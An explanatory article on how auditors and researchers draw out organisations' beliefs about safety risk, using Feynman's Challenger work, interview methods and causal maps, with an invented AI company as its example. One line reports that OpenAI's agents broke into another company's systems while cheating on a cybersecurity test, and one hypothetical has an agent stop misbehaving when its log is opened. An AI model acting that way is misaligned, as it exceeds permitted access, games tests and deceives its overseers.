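# Eliciting organisations' internal models of safety risk, and how incentives distort them

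## What an organisation's internal model of risk is

An organisation's internal model of risk is the set of working beliefs about what could go wrong there, why, and how fast. Some of these beliefs are in people's heads and others are built into procedures. Auditors, regulators and researchers try to draw them out because outsiders can rarely observe the risk itself and people inside the organisation act on what they believe. Few people in a large organisation have a complete picture, and those who have a worrying one may have good reasons to keep it to themselves. Spaceflight, aviation, medicine and heavy industry have decades of experience with this problem, which AI companies now face too.

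In an invented example, an interviewer asks three people at an AI company what is most likely to cause a serious safety failure there in the next year.

An engineer who helps monitor her company's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, describes the backlog of incidents her team has logged. An incident is an event in which a system did something unsafe or nearly did. Incidents arrive faster than four people can investigate them, so the team closes the easy ones and leaves the strange ones open. She thinks one of the strange ones will matter sooner or later.

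The safety lead says that each new model can do things nobody had in mind when writing the existing tests, and that new tests take months, so the company knows less about each release than about the one before. The executive thinks the main danger is being slow, because if a less careful competitor pulls ahead, the company will lose customers to it, along with the money that pays for safety work.

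All three could be right, but none of them described the loop that connects their concerns. The executive's worry drives the release schedule, which leaves the safety lead with too few tests. Untested behaviour then ends up in the engineer's queue after release, and the people clearing that queue are the ones who would otherwise be writing tests.

Each of them has a mental model, a working picture of what causes what, how strongly and how quickly. The interviewer's question is a small piece of elicitation, which means any structured procedure for getting people to state what they know or believe. The queue is an accumulation (also called a "stock"), a quantity that builds up or drains over time. Its flows, the rates at which it fills and empties, are the numbers of incidents opened and closed per week. The queue grows as long as more incidents are opened than closed. The circle is a feedback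 loop, a chain of causes that returns to its starting point. This loop amplifies whatever starts it. Other loops counteract a change, as when the executive, alarmed by a long queue, hires more investigators, who shorten it.

The physicist Richard Feynman actually ran a cruder version of this exercise in 1986, as a member of the presidential commission on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Feynman (1987) describes asking three engineers and a middle manager at NASA's Marshall centre to write down, on slips of paper, the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all put it at about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, the manager said he was 100 percent confident, minus a tiny amount, which he then put at 1 in 100,000.

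Feynman read this as a gap between engineers and management, but his own appendix to the commission's report complicates that a little. The appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, gives estimates of 1 in 300 from engineers at Marshall, 1 in 100,000 from NASA management, and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent engineer who consulted for NASA. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, much closer to management's figure than to that of the Marshall engineers. People's estimates may depend as much on who employs them as on the work they do.

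### How an organisation can hold a belief

It is a little odd to say that a company believes something. When the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön proposed in the early 1970s that organisations learn, distinguished social scientists told them that only individuals do. *Organizational Learning II* (Argyris and Schön, 1996) replies with cases where what an organisation does differs from what its members think or could be expected to achieve. A welfare agency may go on sorting clients into categories such as "dysfunctional families" long after its own social workers know that the categories miss what matters. When a mistake has become too big to admit, an organisation may persist in a course that every one of its members thinks foolhardy. Conversely, an army or a telephone company with unexceptional members can perform brilliantly for a time because of its structures and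 procedures.

So beliefs about risk are held in at least three places. Individuals have their own, like the engineer's view of her queue. Groups share beliefs that "everyone here knows" and that a newcomer picks up within a month. Some beliefs are built into procedures and objects, where they can outlast the people who put them there. Argyris and Schön sort these procedures and objects into maps (organisation charts, workflow diagrams), memories (files, databases, accounts) and programs (policies, protocols, guidelines). People need them because each member has only a partial picture of the whole, and in a large organisation nobody can correct that picture just by talking to everyone else.

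AI companies keep a good deal of their thinking about risk in this third place. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. Four kinds of artefact come up repeatedly:

- A safety evaluation is a test. Researchers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse how it responds, looking either for dangerous abilities or for bad behaviour.
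- An incident record describes something that went wrong, or nearly did. In 2026 OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.
- A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangers it will look for in its models and what it will do on finding them.
- A system card is the document that a company publishes with a new model, setting out the tests it ran and the results.

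Each of these rests on assumptions. A set of evaluations reflects somebody's view of which behaviours are worth testing. A dashboard that counts open incidents without giving their age makes a two-day-old case look the same as a six-month-old one, and a manager who reads it every week will probably start to treat them the same. Passed evaluations are reassuring only if behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research doubts that it reliably does, and told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings of the test.

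### What people state and what they act on

In Argyris and Schön's work, a "theory of action" has the form "if you want consequence C in situation S, do A". It also includes the values that make C worth wanting and the assumptions that make A seem likely to work. Their best-known distinction is between the espoused theory, which people offer to explain or justify what they do, and the theory-in-use, which is implicit in what they actually do.

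The invented company's safety framework might contain this espoused theory: if a model may be dangerous (S) and we want to prevent harm (C), we hold the release until the tests are complete (A). Suppose that in practice, when tests run late and the launch date cannot move, staff record a provisional pass and finish testing afterwards. That is the theory-in-use, which nobody wrote down. An outsider could infer it by comparing release dates with the dates on the test reports, but only as a hypothesis, because more than one theory can fit the same behaviour.

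Argyris and Schön give two reasons why a theory-in-use stays unwritten. It can be indescribable, because people know more than they can put into words, or undiscussable, because pointing out its mismatch with official policy would embarrass or threaten somebody. In either case, a plain interview tends to miss it. *Chris Argyris*, on the education site infed, quotes their 1974 observation that people asked how they would behave in a given situation usually answer with their espoused theory.

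Reading a company's documents has the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives NVIDIA a score of 75% for strong risk culture because its framework mentions embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. That mention is good evidence of NVIDIA's espoused theory, but it is little evidence of what its engineers do when they are busy.

Argyris and Schön also claimed that nearly everyone, under threat, acts to win and to avoid embarrassment, whatever they say they do. That claim deserves more caution because, as *Chris Argyris* notes, Argyris and his associates did the great bulk of the research behind it. The basic distinction between policy and practice doesn't depend on that claim, because one can check in any organisation whether the two match.

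### Who asks, and what for

The company is usually the first to ask its employees about risk. In its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, NVIDIA writes that talking to its engineers reveals their hunches, early signs of danger and how they handle safety informally. A company wants these answers so it can decide what to fix, but employees know it may also use them to decide whose project to delay.

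Auditors ask about a company's internal model of risk so that they can check what it tells outsiders. Brundage and colleagues want third parties to verify developers' safety claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. They list staff interviews among the kinds of access an auditor needs, along with training processes and governance records. Demand for this work has jumped. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

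How freely auditors can talk to staff is disputed. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that people from four outside organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Such interviews "help you find your blind spots," she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. Under terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of the four, cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If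 OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

Regulators ask to decide whether to step in, and often have the legal power to compel an answer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide probe into AI companies. Journalists ask in order to publish. The engineer with the queue may well describe it differently when she is giving evidence to a regulator than when she is asking her manager for more staff.

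Academic researchers mostly want to explain how people in a certain job think, and any single answer matters less to them. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 IBM developers about the risks of the AI agents they were building. The team organised its questions around what stops people from dealing with a risk, which could be a lack of awareness, motivation or ability. That scheme has no obvious place for a risk that a developer knows about but would rather not mention. The lead author, who conducted the interviews, worked at IBM Research at the time, as did colleagues who helped code the transcripts. The team brought in authors from outside IBM to guard against bias in the analysis, but this doesn't address what a developer may choose to leave out when talking to someone from the same company.

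### Three points at which error enters

An organisation may understate a risk for three reasons. Its people may not see the risk, they may see it but come to believe it is acceptable, or they may believe it is serious and not say so. In each case they give much the same answer, roughly "we have this under control". Feynman could not tell which had happened from NASA management's figure of 1 in 100,000. He wrote that management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "for whatever purpose, be it for internal or external consumption", which leaves open whether the managers believed their own figure.

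People often miss a risk because of their role in the organisation. In the IBM interviews, 19 of the 35 developers talked about inaccurate models, a problem they met every day, but Lee and colleagues found them less attuned to harms further from the product, such as lost jobs. Promising such people confidentiality doesn't help, because they aren't withholding anything. New information does help, whether it comes from measuring something that nobody measured before or from bringing the engineer, the safety lead and the executive together so that each hears what the others know.

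Information helps much less when people already know about a danger and have come to accept it. NASA had plenty of data on cracks in the turbine blades of the shuttle's engines. America's aviation regulator counts a cracked blade as a failure, but Feynman recounts that NASA's officials came to count only a blade that had broken right through, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later named this kind of drift the normalisation of deviance. Groupthink, a close-knit group's drive for agreement, can speed it up. People who have drifted this way will sincerely reassure even an interviewer they trust completely. Someone, preferably a person who never had to approve an exception, has to go back to the standard from before the exceptions began and ask whether anyone had a good reason to change it. Argyris and Schön call it double-loop learning when people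 revise the values and norms they work to, and single-loop learning when they only correct their performance against them. This drift is avoidable. Feynman found that the engineers and managers working on the shuttle's flight software talked freely and took care not to change their criteria during flight reviews.

Other people think a risk is serious but keep quiet. This is a reporting distortion, a systematic gap between what someone believes about a risk and what they say about it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes that account.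 Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will give careful answers. Training or a better dashboard will not change that, because they already know what is wrong. The remedy has to change what happens to people who speak. A coalition of evaluators has demanded immunity from retaliation for its members, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports, and the employees they interview need it at least as much.

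People sometimes stay silent for reasons other than fear. At Kennedy Space Center, Feynman found that the workmen who assembled the shuttle's boosters had noticed all kinds of problems and had ideas for fixing them. But they had to report observations in writing, and many were not good at writing memos, so they kept quiet. Their supervisor, who never talked to them directly, had concluded that workmen were no longer what they used to be. He needed to talk to them to learn what they knew, because reading more written reports would not have helped.

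## Interviewing practitioners about risk

To learn how someone thinks a risk works, an interviewer needs more than a list of their worries. Oregon Sea Grant's *Mental Models Interviewing*, a guide for officials and researchers, compares a mental model to a model aeroplane kit. The interviewer has to find out which pieces the other person thinks are in the box and how they think the pieces fit together, which mostly means finding out what they think causes what.

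### Conducting the interview

An interviewer could start by asking managers who their experts are, but managers may name the wrong people. Organisations often judge expertise by rank or years of service, and Klein and MacGregor (1988) warn in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* that rank and service don't always match how well someone does the job. The best people may also be too busy to take part, and some experts don't like talking about what they know. In the invented AI company with the engineer, the safety lead and the executive, the person who best understands the strange incidents could be a contractor none of the three would think to mention.

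In *Using Causal Mapping in the Analysis of Semi-structured Interviews*, Pyrko and Dörfler draw on 29 one-hour interviews about how staff in Scotland's National Health Service learn from each other. They chose some people deliberately and found others by snowball sampling, in which interviewees suggest further interviewees. Snowballing might well lead to the contractor, but it might also stay within a circle of friends, so it helps to ask each person to suggest a colleague who disagrees with them.

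A couple of dozen interviews with randomly chosen employees will turn up most widely held beliefs, but the interviewer has to go looking for rare knowledge. If a share *p* of a large workforce knows about a problem and the interviewer picks *n* people at random, the chance of missing everyone who knows is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 27 interviews, that chance is about 6% if one employee in ten knows about the problem, and about 76% if one in a hundred does.

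Interviewing people one at a time is usually better. *Eliciting Group Knowledge for Model-Building* (Richardson, Vennix and colleagues) cites considerable evidence that groups generate information best when members work separately and somebody pools the results. In open discussion, strong personalities can sway the others, and the group may settle on a few ideas too early. But colleagues interviewed separately don't hear each other, so they may never notice how their worries connect.

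Interviewers should open with a question that lets the engineer choose what to discuss, such as "What could cause a serious safety failure here?" If they ask "How worried are you about the backlog?", they have already suggested that the backlog is what matters. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts a list of broad questions, though he gradually changed the questions in response to their feedback and didn't always word them the same way. He asked whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how this would most likely happen, and only then asked for a probability. He also asked people to answer from their own picture of the world rather than defer to others. Some said his definition of human-level AI was bad and answered a question they preferred, which made their answers harder to compare but showed how they divided up the subject.

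Next, the interviewer asks what causes each effect the practitioner describes, how strong it is and how long it takes to show. Suppose the engineer says that her team misses things when the queue gets long. People might be skimming the logs, or related incidents might be going to different investigators who never compare notes, and these causes would need different remedies. To learn the strength, the interviewer might ask whether doubling the queue would make the team miss a few more incidents or most of them. To learn the delay, the interviewer might ask how soon anyone would notice if the team began skimming today. If the answer is six months, this month's good results are evidence of how carefully the team worked six months ago.

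Words like "because" and "in order to" often signal a causal claim. An experienced interviewer can sketch these claims during the conversation as a causal map, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Pyrko and Dörfler note that even a messy sketch can expose gaps in an argument, including points the interviewer has not understood, while there is still time to ask about them. They drew their maps afterwards from recordings because the person drawing them was new to causal mapping.

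If an interviewer asks an engineer how the team handles serious incidents in general, the answer will probably be the espoused theory. If the interviewer asks about the last serious incident, the engineer has to say who noticed it, what they did first and why it is still open.

At the end, the interviewer shows the practitioner the account and asks her to correct it. Some of her changes will fix real misunderstandings. But people may also soften what they said once they see it written down, so the interviewer keeps the first version and asks about the differences.

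### Comparing beliefs with an expert diagram

The mental models approach was designed for communicating risks. According to *Mental Models Interviews* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2012), this requires understanding both the risk and what the audience already believes about it. Researchers first draw an influence diagram with experts, showing which factors affect which others. They then hold open interviews to find out what other people believe and how they express it. Finally, they write a structured questionnaire based on the interviews and give it to a larger sample.

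The interviews come before the questionnaire because they can reveal beliefs the team might not have thought to ask about. The questionnaire then measures how common those beliefs are, which the interviews alone can't show. Together, the three stages produce a list of gaps and misconceptions, with an estimate of how many people share each one.

*The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications* (Mayer and Bruine de Bruin, 2014) discusses adapting the approach to emerging technologies. In an AI company, the expert diagram may be the hard part, because AI safety experts disagree about basics. Seven of the 17 experts McLean interviewed expected the first human-level AI to be much like the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, while two explicitly rejected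 it. The interviews ran from March 2023 to February 2024, when GPT-4 was a leading model, so the experts' comments on AI's abilities are out of date. But McLean's finding that the field was more divided than outsiders might think is still a reason to be wary of drawing a single expert diagram. An employee who leaves out one of the experts' arrows probably has something to learn when the experts are mostly right. Where the experts disagree, it would be safer to mark the arrows as disputed and not count an employee as mistaken for rejecting them.

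McLean also warns that if seven people expressed a view, the other ten didn't necessarily disagree, because not every topic came up in every interview. Similarly, 19 of 35 developers in the IBM study talked about inaccurate models, but the other 16 may have been just as worried. A questionnaire solves this problem by asking everyone the same question.

### Drawing a relationship as a graph

Interviewees use words like "a lot" and "eventually", which are hard to compare and impossible to put into a simulation. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation to Improve Mental and Formal Models*, Ford and Sterman (1997) offer a procedure for turning such statements into curves. They argue that the extra precision helps people even if nobody builds the simulation.

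A facilitator explains the purpose, picks a single relationship, defines its two variables and shows a worked example from another field. Each expert then works alone. They picture the process, narrate what happens to themselves and take notes. They then write down anchor points, values they are confident about, with a reason for each, before drawing a curve through them. Afterwards the experts explain their curves to each other and look for the causes of any differences. The facilitator does not push them to agree.

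The worked example was the steel frame of a ten-storey building. Builders can't put up a floor until the one below is in place. If *c* is the percentage of the steelwork they have finished, the percentage that is either finished or ready to be worked on is

A(*c*) = min(*c* + 10, 100).

At the start they can work on the ground floor, which is 10% of the frame. Once they have finished nine floors, the tenth is available and A reaches 100.

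Ford and Sterman tried the procedure on a project to develop a computer chip. In seven workshops averaging 45 minutes, with two to five people in each, they collected 23 curves. Each was an estimate of how much of the work in one phase people could do, given how much of that phase or an earlier one was complete. The widest disagreement was over how soon designers could start. A marketing representative thought designers could do most of their work when colleagues had defined very little of the product. The designer and the design manager thought designers needed roughly half of the specifications before doing any significant work. For most of the phase, the marketer's estimate and the designer's differed by more than half of the design job. Marketing and design had clashed before, and seeing the curves side by side helped them understand why.

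The procedure also exposed mistakes. A process engineer's first curve showed less work "finished or available" than was already finished, which is impossible, so the engineer redrew it. Another expert couldn't picture the process until the facilitator helped break the work into smaller pieces.

At the invented AI company, the horizontal axis could be the number of open incidents per investigator, and the vertical axis the share of new incidents fully investigated. The engineer and the executive might agree that the share is 100% with no backlog and falls as the backlog grows. But the executive might draw a gradual decline and the engineer a sudden drop. If the engineer is right and the team is close to that drop, a few more incidents could greatly reduce the share investigated, and one extra investigator could prevent this. In an ordinary interview, both might have said only that a longer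 queue makes things worse.

The evidence for the procedure is fairly limited. Ford and Sterman judged their own method on a single project, without comparing it with another. The participants already knew Ford and Sterman's general approach to modelling, and several had training in systems thinking. Executives or lawyers might find it harder to draw curves. Even a precise curve records only a person's opinion, which may be wrong.

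### Going back over a real event

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s while studying fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute. *Critical Decision Method*, on Klein's website, describes it as an interview about a real, non-routine past event that called for expert decisions. The event must be non-routine because, as Klein and MacGregor explain, many trained people can handle routine problems and expertise often shows only on rare ones.

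The interviewer takes the person through the event several times, usually getting the story on the first pass and putting it in order on the next. On later passes, the interviewer asks what the person noticed at each decision, what they expected to happen, what else they considered and what a beginner would have missed. The interview produces a list of the cues that mattered, a diagram of how the person's understanding of the situation developed, and a classification of how they made each decision.

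This helps elicit tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. Klein and MacGregor compare expertise to fluency in a language, which nobody can explain by listing grammar rules and vocabulary. The engineer may be unable to define a "strange" incident, but she can probably say what bothered her about a particular one, perhaps that the agent stopped misbehaving as soon as somebody opened its log. A colleague could then look for that cue in other incidents. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* reports interviews that used this method with expert debuggers of complex computer systems, whose work is similar to hers.

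The method depends on memory, and people who know how an event ended may remember the warning signs as clearer than they were. It also needs a past event to ask about, so it can't cover a catastrophe that hasn't happened, although a near miss may serve instead. A queue that grows by three incidents a week may never require anyone to make a decision at a particular moment, so the method could miss it.

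### How the setting changes the answer

These procedures produce different results because their designers had different aims, but smaller choices also affect what people say. In *Eliciting mental models*, Jones, Ross and colleagues (2014) asked people in Australia how creeks work. They compared two tasks (a spoken interview and a drawing that the person talked through) and two places (beside a creek and at home). The task made very little difference to the models people expressed, but the place made more. Beside a creek, people mentioned more concepts and were more specific, while at home their models were typically more generic and dense. In diagrams of this kind, density usually means how many of the possible links between concepts are present.

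Neither version is obviously better. The creek probably reminded people of things they would otherwise have left out, whereas at home they may have thought more about how everything connects. Similarly, in a company, the answers of an engineer interviewed at her desk and an executive interviewed in a meeting room may differ partly because of the rooms. Interviewing everyone in the same kind of place avoids this, and interviewing each person in both would be better still. Even a desk provides only some of the cues, so if the engineer's dashboard doesn't show how old each incident is, she may not think to mention age.

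The interviewer can also affect the answers. An AI system could interview hundreds of employees and ask each the same questions in the same words, which would make their answers easier to compare and reduce the small-sample problem. People might admit more to a machine because they feel less judged, or they might admit less because their employer can search the transcripts. A test of such a system would have to vary both who asks the questions and who keeps the transcripts, because otherwise the two effects would be hard to tell apart.

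### What AI practitioners have told researchers

Researchers have studied how AI companies handle risk mainly through interviews. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and related concerns. Interviews appeared in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 studies used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three reported contextual inquiry, which means watching and questioning people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know much less about practitioners' behaviour than about their accounts of it.

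In more than 120 of the studies, companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development, and the people doing it were short of time, money and staff. More than 120 also found that practitioners lacked the knowledge or training to do this work well. In over 100, the available guidelines and tools were too abstract or general to help with particular products. Some of the details are ones that few companies would publish. For example, Deng and colleagues report that some organisations told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of actively looking for harmful biases.

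The repetition is strong evidence that these complaints are common, but weaker evidence of how companies weigh risk, because the studies mostly recruited machine learning engineers, responsible AI specialists and user researchers. People in those jobs are well placed to see that safety work lacks resources, but almost any specialist would like a bigger budget. Deng and colleagues want future studies to include more executives, lawyers, product managers and compliance and procurement staff, some of whom make the decisions that the interviewees complain about.

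The review also finds improvement. Before about 2022, many developers didn't think fairness or transparency had much to do with their work. More recent participants can explain why these matter, and many work in companies with formal procedures and dedicated staff. The best evidence for a change in attitudes comes from a researcher who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same people again in 2023. They thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Most of the other comparisons involve different people at different companies. Some of the improvement may be in the espoused theory, since employees who have had several years of training will have learned what to say. Deng and colleagues caution that awareness doesn't always change what people prioritise day to day.

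The studies lean heavily towards the West. Deng and colleagues put the share that recruited in the United States at about 80% in one place and 38% in another, but it was the most common country by either figure. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia. Most looked at older, predictive kinds of AI rather than the generative systems that now matter most. Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind remain understudied, and it is unclear whether the findings apply to them. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have written studies of the type they were reviewing, which gives them unusual knowledge of the field but also some stake in its methods.

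### Who is missing, and what they may not say

People who agree to be interviewed may differ from those who decline. McLean looked for a variety of opinions and backgrounds, but also for senior people he could easily track down. Everyone he asked was at least somewhat persuaded that AI could be an existential risk. Many of them criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential AI safety organisation, but none of the staff he approached there were available to reply. Inside a company, the volunteers may be the people with a grievance or those proudest of their work. An interviewer can at least record who declined and which teams they came from, because an entire incident team being too busy to talk is evidence about its queue of incidents.

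An employee bound by a confidentiality agreement may describe a danger only in general terms, and the interviewer may mistake this for vagueness or ignorance. Employees who are afraid to speak may give the same vague answers even without an agreement. It helps to ask at the start which subjects are off limits, and to record "I can't discuss that" separately from "I don't know". If five people on the same team can't discuss the same model, the interviewer knows to ask for documents about it. Agreements can also limit what the interviewer may publish, as they do for Apollo Research's conversations with OpenAI's staff.

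## Turning what people say into causal maps

A dozen interviews produce more text than anyone can keep in their head. In *Extracting Variables and Causal Links from Interview Data*, El Halabi, Doolan and Cardew-Hall report finding over 100 variables and causal links in more than 35,000 words of transcripts and notes from 13 interviews about car recycling in Australia. A causal map fits such material onto a page or two. It can also reveal a feedback loop that no single interviewee described, because one person may supply some of the links and a colleague the rest.

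### From transcript to arrows

The coder, the person who makes the map, first marks every passage in which the speaker claims that one thing affects another. Some are easy to miss because they contain no causal word, such as "We were two people down that month and the odd one got past us." Kenzie, Wakeland and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping mental models through an improved method for identifying causal structures*, also look for feedback loops that speakers only imply. Someone who says that a delay put the team "even further behind" probably has in mind a loop in which being behind causes more delay.

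The coder then names each variable as a quantity that can rise or fall, such as "hours of testing per model" rather than "testing". Names like "lack of testing" are best avoided, because readers lose track of what a fall in a lack means. The coder also has to check that people mean the same thing by the same word. The engineer at the invented AI company may use "incidents" for everything in her queue, while the executive uses it only for the ones that reached the newspapers.

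Each arrow runs from a cause to an effect and has a sign. A plus means that a rise in the cause leaves the effect higher than it would otherwise have been, and a fall leaves it lower. A minus means that a rise leaves the effect lower and a fall leaves it higher. The sign describes how the two are related, not what happened on a particular occasion, so "we cut testing and incidents went up" and "we tested more and incidents went down" both give a minus arrow from testing to incidents. Beginners often get the sign wrong when two things fall together. For example, fewer testers means less testing, so the arrow from testers to testing is a plus.

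To find the loops, the coder follows the arrows from a variable until they lead back to it, counting the minus signs on the way. Each minus reverses the direction of the change. After an even number of reversals (or none) the change comes back pointing the way it started, so the loop amplifies it. After an odd number it comes back reversed, so the loop counteracts it. If each arrow has a value *s* of +1 or −1, the sign of a loop with *n* arrows is

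*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ,

where +1 means amplifying and −1 means counteracting.

El Halabi and colleagues found a counteracting loop in what the recyclers said about hiring. Taking on workers raises labour costs, which leads owners to look for savings. They train their staff or replace unskilled workers, which makes the workforce more efficient, and a more efficient business needs fewer workers. Only the last of the loop's five arrows is negative. Some of the researchers' questions, including those about the industry's challenges and outlook, produced no arrows because the answers were either too detailed to follow up or too speculative. Risk mapping can run into the same problem, since asking what might go wrong invites speculation.

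Finally, the coder keeps a table that links every variable and arrow in the map to the words it came from. This is the last step of the method in *Building confidence in causal maps generated from purposive text data* (Kim and Andersen, 2012). Before that, the coder finds themes, picks out individual causal claims, draws each claim as words and arrows, and combines similar ones into a simpler map. Kim and Andersen demonstrated the method on verbatim transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. Such transcripts are useful because the speakers were arguing over a real decision, with no interviewer steering them. An AI company that records its launch meetings has similar material.

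Without the table, nobody else can tell whether an arrow came from the engineer or from the coder, but it is tempting to skip because the method takes a lot of work. Software can save time by flagging variables that appear in the same paragraph, although people may mention two things together without thinking that one causes the other.

The table also makes clear that the map shows people's claims about causes. Causal Map (2026), which makes software for this kind of coding, distinguishes between an arrow that means X affects Y and one that means a certain person said X affects Y. Interviews can establish only that the person said it.

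### A worked example

Suppose the safety lead at the invented company says this:

1. "When we fall behind schedule, there's more pressure to release."
2. "Then they cut testing."
3. "Problems we would have caught turn up after launch."
4. "My testers have to drop the next model to deal with those, which puts us further behind."
5. "After a bad month the executives get worried and give us our testing time back."
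6. "That lasts until everyone has forgotten about it."

The coder might turn this into six variables and seven arrows:

| Cause | Effect | Sign | Sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Days behind schedule | Pressure to release | + | 1 |
| Pressure to release | Hours of testing per model | − | 2 |
| Hours of testing per model | Incidents after launch | − | 3 |
| Incidents after launch | Testers working on incidents | + | 4 |
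| Testers working on incidents | Days behind schedule | + | 4 |
| Incidents after launch | Executives' concern | + | 5 |
| Executives' concern | Hours of testing per model | + | 5 |

The first five arrows form a loop. Falling behind raises the pressure to release, which cuts testing. Less testing leads to more incidents, which take testers away and put the company further behind. This loop has two minus signs, so it amplifies any change. The other loop runs from testing to incidents to the executives' concern and back to testing. It has one minus sign, so it counteracts change. When testing falls too far, incidents frighten the executives into restoring it.

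The coder made some choices here, such as turning "a bad month" into a number of incidents. The safety lead may have meant a single terrible one, so it would be worth asking her. The map also can't show which loop dominates. More incidents lead to less testing by one route and more by the other, and the result depends on how strong each route is and how fast it works. Curves like those that Ford and Sterman collected from chip designers could help estimate the strengths. Sentence 6 has no arrow because it is about how long the executives' concern lasts, which a plain map can't show, although it may be the most important thing she said.

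### Comparing and merging maps

Suppose the engineer's map matches the safety lead's except for the last arrow. In the engineer's experience, the executives worry after a bad month, but the release date never moves and testing stays short.

Pluchinotta, Salvia and Zimmermann (2022), in *The importance of eliciting stakeholders' system boundary perceptions*, review ways of comparing maps and list three ways that two maps can differ: one has a variable that the other lacks, both have the same variables but only one links them, or both have the link but give it different strengths. They warn that people who mention the same factor may disagree about what it causes. The engineer and the safety lead would both mention executives' concern, so a simple count of topics would show them in perfect agreement.

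A common way to put a number on the difference is the distance ratio, which Lívia Markóczy and Jeff Goldberg refined in 1995. The analyst writes each map as a grid with a row and a column for every variable. A cell holds +1 or −1 if the row variable affects the column variable, and 0 if it doesn't. For two maps with the same *p* variables, the distance is the sum of the differences between matching cells, divided by the largest sum possible:

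*D* = Σ |*a*ᵢⱼ − *b*ᵢⱼ| / 2*p*(*p* − 1).

A distance of 0 means the maps are identical. With six variables, the largest possible sum is 60. The engineer's and the safety lead's maps differ by 1 in one cell, so the distance is 1/60, or less than 2%. But the arrow missing from the engineer's map is the one that closes the counteracting loop, so the engineer, unlike the safety lead, believes that the company has no brake.

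Schaffernicht and Groesser (2009), in *What's in a mental model of a dynamic system?*, make the same complaint using two textbook maps of a growing company. One has 8 variables and 11 links, the other 13 variables and 17 links. They share six variables and only three links. The distance ratio is 22/203, or 10.84%, which suggests that the maps are very similar. (The largest possible sum looks to be 212 rather than 203, but this hardly changes the result.) The ratio is low because most pairs of variables in most maps have no link between them, and it counts a link missing from both maps as agreement. If we count only the links that were drawn, the shared ones make up 27% of those in the smaller map and 18% of those in the larger, which suggests that the maps are quite different. But both maps give the same account of the company through the same four loops, one in more detail than the other.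 Schaffernicht and Groesser recommend comparing variables, links and loops separately, and examining the differences as well as counting them.

Merging maps is harder than comparing them. The coder can put every arrow from every map onto one sheet, which works well when people know about different things but not when they contradict each other. Suppose five people say that incidents bring testing back (+1) and five say that incidents take up the testers' time (−1). If the coder averages their answers, the result is 0, the same as if all ten thought incidents made no difference, and the arrow disappears from the merged map despite the disagreement. In the safety lead's account, both groups are right because incidents affect testing in both ways. It is better to keep both arrows, note how many people drew each one and what their jobs are, and ask them for the steps between incidents and testing.

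Disagreements of this kind can last for years among people who meet regularly and see the same data. *Policy by Committee* (Laarits, Matthies and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract the arguments members of the Federal Open Market Committee made between 1976 and 2019. Members differed persistently over questions such as how much a tight labour market pushes up inflation. These differences helped explain their forecasts, even though 82% of their arguments cited public information. Averaging their maps would have removed much of what made them disagree.

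The committee gave more weight to members whose recent forecasts had been the most accurate. Laarits and colleagues show with a theoretical model that this can improve decisions when recent data are informative, but can also make a group overreact to noise. If an AI company did the same, a few months without a serious failure would give more influence to people who think testing can safely be shorter, though such failures are probably too rare for a few months to show who is right.

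### Building one map together

In group model building, people who know a problem build one causal map together with a facilitator's help. They can argue about an arrow during the session, so the coder doesn't have to settle it alone afterwards.

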